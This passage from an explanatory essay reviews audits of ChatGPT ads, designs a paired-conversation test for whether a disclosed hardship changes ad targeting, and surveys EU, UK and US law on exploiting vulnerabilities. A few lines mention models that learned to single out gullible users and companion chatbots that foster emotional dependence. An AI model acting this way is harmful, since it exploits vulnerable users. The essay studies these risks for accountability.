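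The main audit of who sees ChatGPT's ads is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published on 5 August 2026. Three of them discussed it for the Brookings Institution in October (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*). In November, Pouryousef and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one audit of real chatbot ads.

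Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study in which researchers created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. The accounts entered 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads, just under three per hundred conversations. The ads were clearly distinct from ChatGPT's answers.

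Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of an ad were multiplied by 0.98, which compounds to a drop of about 64% over $50,000. Because the published figure of 0.98 is rounded, the true drop in the odds could be anywhere from about 53% to 72%. Using the published figure, if an account from a neighbourhood with a median income of $40,000 saw ads in 4% of its conversations, one from a $90,000 neighbourhood would see them in about 1.5%.

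The researchers could not determine what caused the pattern, and their study is not evidence that OpenAI targets poorer people on purpose. The conversations may have differed between accounts, or advertisers may have targeted particular places. OpenAI uses general location even when personalisation is off, so neighbourhood could have been a proxy for income. The researchers found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They also studied income, not hardship. Seeing more ads does not necessarily mean seeing worse ones, and two-thirds more ads for kitchenware would matter far less than a few more for expensive loans.

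SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, entered 50,006 commercial prompts in July 2026 and got an ad on 25.94% of them, and on 28.69% of those in its healthcare category. The healthcare rate does not show that OpenAI broke its rule about health conversations. As Search Engine Journal points out, SE Ranking chose commercial queries and did not publish the prompts. A question about which electric toothbrush to buy, for example, could count as healthcare without revealing anything about the user's health.

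SE Ranking tested the claim that ads are relevant more directly, by comparing each ad with its own prompt and with random prompts. It found that 14.35% of the ads shown were no closer in meaning to their own prompt than to a random one. The share was 2.6% for pets and 54.2% for news and politics. If ChatGPT's targeting often misses the subject altogether, some ads will reach people in distress even if the operator intends otherwise.

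### A test with paired conversations

None of these audits compares users in hardship with otherwise identical users who are not. An outsider could make that comparison with invented users, much as the antidepressant trial used actors. For example, two users could hold conversations that differ only in one disclosed hardship, both asking for help planning a week of family dinners. One adds that they have lost their job and are two months behind on the rent, while the other adds, at similar length, that they have changed jobs and moved to a new flat.

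The two conversations should take place at the same time, because advertisers' budgets run out during the day. They should come from new accounts with the same plan, type of device and location. The tester then records whether an ad appears, what it is for and what the product costs.

Wang and colleagues at Microsoft used two controls that would help here. They repeated one condition unchanged, which shows how much the results vary when nothing differs. They compared "Jobs for female" with "Jobs for women" to separate the effect of the group from the effect of the wording. A tester could likewise describe the arrears in several ways to check that the result does not depend on a single phrase.

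If OpenAI's placement rule works, the user with arrears should see no ads. A tester can check this with a few hundred conversations. If an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, so if 300 conversations about arrears bring no ads, the true rate is probably below 1%. The tester can then find where the protection ends by weakening the hint until ads appear, from two months of arrears to money being tight, and finally to a request for the cheapest possible dinners with no mention of trouble.

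It takes more work to discover whether a hardship affects ads in later conversations. For this, each account first has one of the two conversations with personalisation turned on. Some days later it asks about something unrelated, such as a sofa. Ads may appear for both groups this time, so the tester is looking for a difference between two rates, which might be small. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

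*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two ad rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a rate of 20% from one of 25%, the tester needs about 1,100 conversations in each group.

A 20% ad rate is realistic for shopping questions but not for most others. *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports an analysis that found ads on 4.47% of American queries. Detecting the same proportional increase from that rate, to about 5.6%, would take about 6,000 conversations per group. Testers should therefore use questions that usually bring ads. They should also measure particular kinds of ad, because loan offers could replace sofa ads without changing the total. Detecting an increase in loan ads from 1% to 2% would take about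 2,300 conversations per group.

These numbers apply only if every conversation is independent. If each account is used for ten conversations, an account that happens to be shown many ads will affect ten results at once, so the tester will need more conversations.

Researchers have already run audits of this size. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a plan for 1,120 automated accounts, of which 826 passed the checks at creation and produced 9,733 days of observations. Losing a quarter of the accounts is tolerable if both groups lose them at the same rate. If one group loses more, the comparison may be biased, so testers should assign the hardship only after an account exists.

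For Meta, the invented user would have to talk to Meta AI about debt and then scroll through Instagram, where the ads appear. Feeds contain many ads, which makes testing easier. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) used software to scroll through 80,169 TikTok videos, of which 24,255 were ads. It also used device price as a proxy for a user's income, which is another reason to keep the device the same when testing whether a chat affects the ads.

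A difference between the groups would show that the hardship affected the ads, but not whether an advertiser, a predicted click or a rule caused it. The test would also miss targeting by uploaded list, because invented users have no borrowing history and so appear on no lender's list. Only the platform can connect a real person's ad to the list used to target it, and OpenAI says it deletes the uploaded files within about a day. To investigate, a regulator would need OpenAI to keep a record of which lists an advertiser used and how the advertiser obtained them.

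## What the law forbids in the European Union, Britain and the United States

No general law in the European Union, Britain or the United States forbids every commercial use of an inferred vulnerability. Operators instead face narrower legal rules. Some restrict particular kinds of data, such as health information. Others forbid a practice, such as exploiting a customer's misfortune, whatever data the seller used. The rest govern particular products, such as expensive loans or mental-health chatbots. A company can change its own advertising policy at will, as OpenAI did seven times in 2026, but laws are harder to change, and breaking them can lead to a fine.

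### When a guess about health counts as health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to a short list of "special categories" of data, which include health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and trade union membership. A company may not process such data unless a specific exception applies. For targeted advertising, the only exception available is explicit consent, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025). Britain kept the same list when it left the EU.

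The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law under which a public website named the partners of people who ran publicly funded bodies. The court held that a partner's name counts as sensitive data because it can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. Case C-21/23, decided in 2024, concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. The court held that the customers' orders were health data, even for medicines that need no prescription, and even though a customer might have been buying for somebody else.

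Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which represents the national privacy regulators, apply such rulings to profiling. Inferred data can belong to a special category even if the inference is wrong or the company was not looking for it. A system that infers depression from messages about waking at four therefore processes health data. A protective filter that makes the same inference also needs a legal ground for it.

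Washington State has a similar rule in its My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024. The act expressly covers health information that an algorithm derives from other data, and a company needs consent to infer it unless the inference is necessary to provide what the person asked for. An assistant may need to consider depression to answer a question about sleep, but it doesn't need to do so to choose an ad. Individuals can sue under the act, which makes it stronger than most American privacy laws.

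None of these rules treats debt as sensitive, but Article 22 of the GDPR might help the tenant who is behind on rent. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Choosing an ad rarely counts as such a decision, but the EDPB lists the use of knowledge about people's vulnerabilities as one factor that could make it count. In 2018, European regulators gave the example of a person in financial difficulty who keeps seeing ads for high-interest loans, takes out these loans and falls further into debt. A company can still make such a decision if it has the person's explicit consent.

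### The European ban on ads based on sensitive profiles

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, bans online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses special categories of data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains that the ban applies even if the user has consented, and even if another company did the profiling.

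How far the rule reaches depends on what "using" sensitive data means. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a social network that records a user's visits to a page about kosher recipes, which suggest that the user is Jewish, and then lets advertisers target people interested in "recipes". On a narrow reading this is legal, because advertisers cannot select people by religion. On a broad reading the network has broken the rule, because its profile draws on data that reveal religion. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius find the broad reading closer to the text. If they are right, a platform is not allowed to use a chat about depression to place someone in a group interested in bedding, even if the group's name is harmless.

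In their view, contextual ads fall outside the ban because they involve no profiling of the reader. They acknowledge that this allows ads for weight-loss pills beside an article on eating disorders. The reasoning is weaker for a chat. Matching the word "mattress" to a mattress ad probably isn't profiling, but software that reads "I've been waking at four for weeks" and estimates what is wrong with the user seems to be evaluating that person's health, which the GDPR counts as profiling.

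Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius also suggest that a company which targets a trait the user has declared has arguably not evaluated anything. On that view, the ban could protect someone whose depression the system infers but not someone who writes "I have depression". The GDPR's requirement of explicit consent would still protect the second person.

It is also uncertain whether Article 26(3) applies to assistants, because it covers online platforms, which store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. Instagram does this, so the ban would cover an Instagram ad that Meta chose because of a conversation with Meta AI about depression, though Meta left the EU out when it began using such conversations for ads. ChatGPT's replies normally go to one person rather than to the public. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine",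 a separate category, and Article 26 does not mention search engines.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform, partly because users can build custom versions of it. OpenAI's ad business might also count as a platform, even if the chat does not. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that ad networks, which place ads on other companies' websites, are online platforms, and OpenAI similarly stores advertisers' material and shows it to the public. However, the DSA exempts minor features that only support another service, and OpenAI could argue that its ads are one of these. The question will become pressing if OpenAI starts offering personalised ads in the European Economic Area, which it did not do at first.

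From January 2027, the designation will also require OpenAI to include its advertising system in a risk assessment, publish a repository of its ads, and give approved researchers access to data, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, and that the Commission has not settled how the designation applies to the rest of the chat.

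An ad repository can reveal violations that users would never notice. CDT's *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025) describes an investigation of the repository that the social network X must publish. The investigation found that major brands, public bodies and financial institutions had targeted ads using what appeared to be data on health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, despite the ban on such targeting.

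### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The EU's AI Act restricts the practice itself, so it can cover debt as well as illness. Article 5(1)(b) has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A violation has four elements, and all of them must be present:

1. A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
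2. The system exploits a vulnerability that is due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation.
3. Its objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or another, or is reasonably likely to.

An operator that runs an ad system containing a language model clearly meets the first condition. In its February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission explains how it interprets the other conditions, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

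Disability includes long-term mental impairments. The Commission gives the example of a mental-health chatbot that exploits its users' limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. Lasting depression could therefore qualify, but a few weeks of low mood probably would not. A "specific" economic situation means belonging to a disadvantaged group, such as people in extreme poverty, and can include temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness. A tenant with several unpaid debts may be covered, while one whose salary is three days late probably is not. The Commission excludes loneliness, reasoning that anyone may experience it.

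Material distortion means a substantial influence that leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done, whether or not anyone intended it. This resembles asking whether the tenant would still take the loan when calm and able to compare it with a credit union's offer.

Significant harm is the hardest element to establish. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, whether it lasts, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. One practice it describes as prohibited is using an algorithm to target ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial trouble. But it also states that advertising is not exploitative in itself, and that the ban does not cover manipulation without significant harm. It considers it manipulation if a hidden system infers consumers' emotions and charges them more when they are most likely to buy.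 If such a system overcharged a sad person by €50 for a mattress, it would probably still be legal under the AI Act.

Systems that learn from clicks are a difficult case. The Commission would not automatically condemn a system whose training data had inadvertently biased it against poor people. It would condemn a provider that knew its system unlawfully discriminated, could expect serious harm, and did nothing. This could discourage companies from checking their systems for discrimination. But the Commission also asks what a provider could reasonably have foreseen, and experiments in which models learned to single out gullible users make such targeting easier to foresee.

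Article 5(1)(a), a neighbouring ban, can protect people with any vulnerability, including loneliness, but it requires a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, and the harm must still be significant. The Commission would apply it to a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to suicidal behaviour, but not to one that uses human-like warmth to hold people's attention without causing serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The ban could cover a character that pleads with a user not to leave, depending on what happens to the user.

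### Unfair practices in Europe and Britain

Consumer law sets a lower threshold. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids practices that breach the standards of honest trading and are likely to cause consumers to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. Regulators do not have to prove that anyone suffered serious harm or even bought anything.

Courts applying the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive normally judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and careful. But if a trader could foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group, vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, courts judge it by its effect on the average member of that group. The directive also bans aggressive practices, which work through harassment, coercion or undue influence. To decide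 whether a practice is aggressive, a court considers whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

That last test closely fits a lender whose agent questions the frightened tenant about the landlord's call. It fits a silent ad less well, because undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure, and an ad that appears at a bad moment may apply none. If the ad system has learned from clicks, the operator may also be able to deny knowing of the misfortune.

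The European Commission reviewed its consumer directives and concluded that they do not deal adequately with personalised practices that exploit vulnerabilities, according to AKD's *The Digital Fairness Act*. It then planned a new law, the Digital Fairness Act. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that the consultation mentioned ads that exploit "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states". That wording would cover all three of our cases without anyone having to classify them as medical.

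The European Parliament's tracking page, *Digital Fairness Act*, lists the proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026. Even if it arrives on time, the Parliament and the member states would still have to agree to it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) thought the act might enter into force by late 2027, so operators do not have to follow it yet.

Consumer groups and industry disagree about whether new rules on vulnerability are needed. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, complains in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that companies trade profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior". CIPL, a think tank with corporate members, objects in *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) that new rules would be redundant and would reduce people's privacy. The privacy objection is strong against a duty to find out who is vulnerable, since a company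 would have to examine everybody, but much weaker against a ban on using people's vulnerabilities to sell to them, which a company can obey by not looking for vulnerabilities.

Britain replaced its version of the directive with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. The act lists age, health, credulity and a person's circumstances among the possible causes of vulnerability. Circumstances can include unpaid rent, a bereavement or loneliness, so this definition is wider than any list of sensitive data. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

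### The American tests of unfairness and deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 law that forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices in most kinds of business. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and that matters to their decision. If a company directs its message at a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

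A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the injury outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, but emotional distress alone usually does not count. The FTC's 1980 policy statement gives the example of sellers who exert undue influence over highly susceptible buyers by promoting fake cures to people with cancer.

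Three cases show how the FTC has applied these tests to advertising and health:

| Company | Service | What the FTC said it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx (2023) | Discounts on medicines | Told Facebook, Google and others about users' medicines and conditions; used lists of people who had bought particular medicines to target ads | $1.5 million penalty |
| BetterHelp (2023) | Online therapy | Promised privacy, then sent advertising companies users' email addresses and information from a mental-health questionnaire | $7.8 million for customers |
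| Monument (2024) | Online alcohol treatment | Promised confidentiality, then shared data on up to 84,000 people with advertising companies | $2.5 million penalty, suspended because it could not pay |

The companies settled, and all three orders restrict or ban sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp had told Facebook which of its users had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's ads to similar people. This used patients' data to make inferences about strangers, but the FTC's complaint was about the patients.

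In all three cases, the company told users it would keep their data private and then passed it to outsiders. An assistant's operator that keeps the data to itself and describes its advertising honestly has done neither. The FTC also argued that sharing health data without clear consent was unfair, and it could try to extend this argument to the use of such data in a company's own ad system. It would have an easier case if an operator broke a specific promise, such as OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers. An outdated promise left on a company's website might also mislead people.

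State attorneys general enforce similar laws. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The lawsuits rely on general consumer-protection laws, so the states don't need to wait for rules written for chatbots.

### Rules for loans, gambling and chatbots

A rule about a product can protect people even if nobody knows why they saw an ad. Since 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has capped interest and fees on short-term, high-cost loans at 0.8% of the amount borrowed per day. A borrower never has to repay more than twice the original loan. A lender can therefore charge at most £72 for a 30-day loan of £300, however desperate the borrower is. Ads for these loans must also carry a warning and direct people to free help with money. The cap still allows the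 lender in our earlier example to charge £50 when competitors would charge £20.

The FCA also has guidance for lenders on treating vulnerable customers, issued in 2021, which sorts the causes of vulnerability into poor health, life events, low resilience and low capability. Its examples include addiction, bereavement, over-indebtedness and little support from others. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, a lender must act in good faith and avoid causing foreseeable harm. A lender that paid to reach people when they were most frightened would struggle to show that it was meeting these duties. The assistant's operator has these duties only if it needs FCA authorisation itself. Introducing borrowers to lenders for a fee can require authorisation, but simply displaying an ad generally does not.

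The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive was due to apply from 20 November 2026. It requires member states to ban loan ads that suggest borrowing will improve a person's financial situation. It also allows them to ban ads that stress how quickly or easily people can get credit, such as those promising money in five minutes.

Some American states cap interest low enough to keep payday lenders out, while others allow several hundred per cent a year. A federal law from 2010 forbids "abusive" practices in consumer finance, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's inability to protect their own interests. This is close to the philosophers' definition of exploitation. The law covers lenders and the companies that serve them, but exempts a company that only sells advertising space. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator said online platforms lose this exemption if they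 help choose who sees an ad. It withdrew that interpretation in May 2025, but the law has not changed, so a court could still agree with it.

Gambling rules also apply mostly to the seller. British gambling companies must stop sending marketing to customers who have excluded themselves, and American states have their own exclusion lists. These rules protect the former gambler only if they signed up to such a scheme, because telling an assistant that they have quit has no legal effect on a casino.

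Utah's HB 452, which the governor signed in March 2025, has the most direct rule on advertising in a chatbot. It applies to mental-health chatbots. If such a chatbot promotes a product, it must clearly identify the ad and disclose who is paying for it. The supplier may not use what a person writes to decide whether to show an ad for another company's product, which product to advertise, or how to present it. According to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), the supplier also needs the user's consent to sell individual health information.

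The Utah law applies without anyone having to decide whether the user is vulnerable or prove harm. But it covers only chatbots that a company presents as able to provide therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. ChatGPT talks with many depressed people, but its operator can say that it is a general assistant. Extending Utah's rule to any conversation about mental health would close this gap, although operators would then have to recognise such conversations.

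Most of the newer laws deal with other dangers. IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026) counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June. These laws commonly require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, respond to signs of self-harm, and give minors extra protection. Oregon's law, for example, requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to help. It takes effect in January 2027, and users can sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Such a law requires operators to infer one kind of vulnerability, so it matters what else they are allowed to do with that inference.

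Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) describes US state proposals that would ban selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising. The provisions IAPP found common to the enacted laws do not include limits on advertising to adults, though individual laws differ.

The two largest states to act since then also focused on children. California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September, makes operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). On 28 October New York's governor signed a law, effective 1 January, that bans a dozen "unsafe" features only when a companion chatbot talks with someone under 18.

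Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI, and there appears to be no federal law specifically on advertising in chatbots. President Trump has tried to restrain state regulation of AI. According to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation*, his executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the threat of lawsuits may make states more cautious.

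### How the rules apply to the three cases

The table shows which rules are most likely to apply if an operator deliberately uses each vulnerability to sell something.

| Case | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant behind on rent | Consumer law; the AI Act if the debts are serious and the loan does great harm | The 2024 consumer act; the FCA's rules for the lender; the price cap | State limits on loans; the ban on abusive practices for the lender |
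| Person with bad sleep and low mood | Explicit consent for health data; a complete ban on profile-based ads if the service is a platform | Explicit consent for health data; the 2024 consumer act | Washington's health data act; the FTC if the operator breaks a promise |
| Former gambler | The same health data rules if the system uses the gambling problem; consumer law | The same health data rules; the 2024 consumer act; self-exclusion | Washington's health data act, probably; state gambling rules |

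The tenant has the least protection from privacy law. The GDPR's list of special categories doesn't include being two months behind on the rent, so an operator may treat that fact like any other personal data, though Article 22 might offer some help. Consumer law is more promising. If a lender's ad is timed to follow the landlord's call and promises fast money without questions, a British regulator could argue that it distorts the decisions of people in foreseeably vulnerable circumstances. But a labelled ad for a loan at a normal price is legal almost everywhere if it would have appeared in any conversation about budgeting.

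By contrast, if the system infers that the person who sleeps badly is depressed and uses this to choose an ad, European privacy law applies whether or not the ad does any harm. An operator needs explicit consent to use the inference even to advertise a good course of therapy, and on a platform it may not do so even with consent. If the system only matches a question about sleep to a mattress ad, it has probably inferred nothing about depression. The question may still reveal something about health, so a cautious operator would show no ad.

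Doctors recognise gambling disorder as a mental illness, so a user's stored remark about having quit gambling is probably health data. Using it to choose a casino ad without explicit consent would break the GDPR. If the user had clicked to accept such ads, a British court would now judge that consent by the objective test in *RTM v Bonne Terre*, unless the Supreme Court changes that test. A contextual system that happens to show an ad for a casino resort to someone who asks for weekend ideas has used no sensitive data and has not knowingly exploited a vulnerability. Only a rule about the product, such as a ban on casino ads, would prevent that.

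### Debt, loneliness and harm that is hard to prove

Lawmakers drew up the lists of sensitive data largely to prevent discrimination and protect intimate facts, which is why the lists include religion and trade union membership. The lists were not meant to cover everything that makes a person easy to exploit. Some American states protect financial information, but usually account numbers and passwords, which are useful to a thief. For a lender looking for frightened customers, it would be more useful to know that someone has £40 left until Friday.

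Adding financial distress to the lists would help, but banks need to know about people's debts, and almost any purchase reveals something about a person's means. A narrower rule would forbid choosing or timing ads based on signs of hardship, without restricting banks' own records.

Loneliness is even harder to bring under these laws. It is not an illness, although it can accompany one, and the European Commission's guidelines do not count it as a specific social situation. Britain's consumer act can cover it as a circumstance that makes someone vulnerable, but only when a trader distorts a consumer's decision. For adults, the new American laws mostly require a reminder that the companion is software, and Cao and colleagues' interviews suggest that such reminders would do little to make people more careful.

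Even where a rule applies, one person can rarely prove harm. If targeted ads raise the share of tenants who take an expensive loan from 2% to 3%, then 3,000 of every 100,000 tenants borrow, 1,000 of them because of the ads. The chance that the ads caused any one borrower's loan is therefore one in three. A civil claimant normally has to show that the ad more likely than not caused the loss, so on these figures alone all 3,000 borrowers could lose their cases, including the 1,000 who borrowed because of the ads.

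Some of the rules avoid this problem. Under European consumer law, it is enough that a practice is likely to change people's decisions. The FTC can add up small losses, and where the law sets a fixed sum per violation, as Oregon's does, people don't have to prove what they lost. A regulator could also order an operator to hand over its records, then compare users who saw the ads with similar users who did not.

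The DSA's ad repositories will help less with this than they did with X. A repository must list the main criteria used to target an ad at particular groups, such as an interest in religion. If a lender advertises to everyone and the software learns from clicks to show the ad mostly to frightened tenants, the lender has chosen no such criterion, and the repository may not show that the ad was aimed at them.
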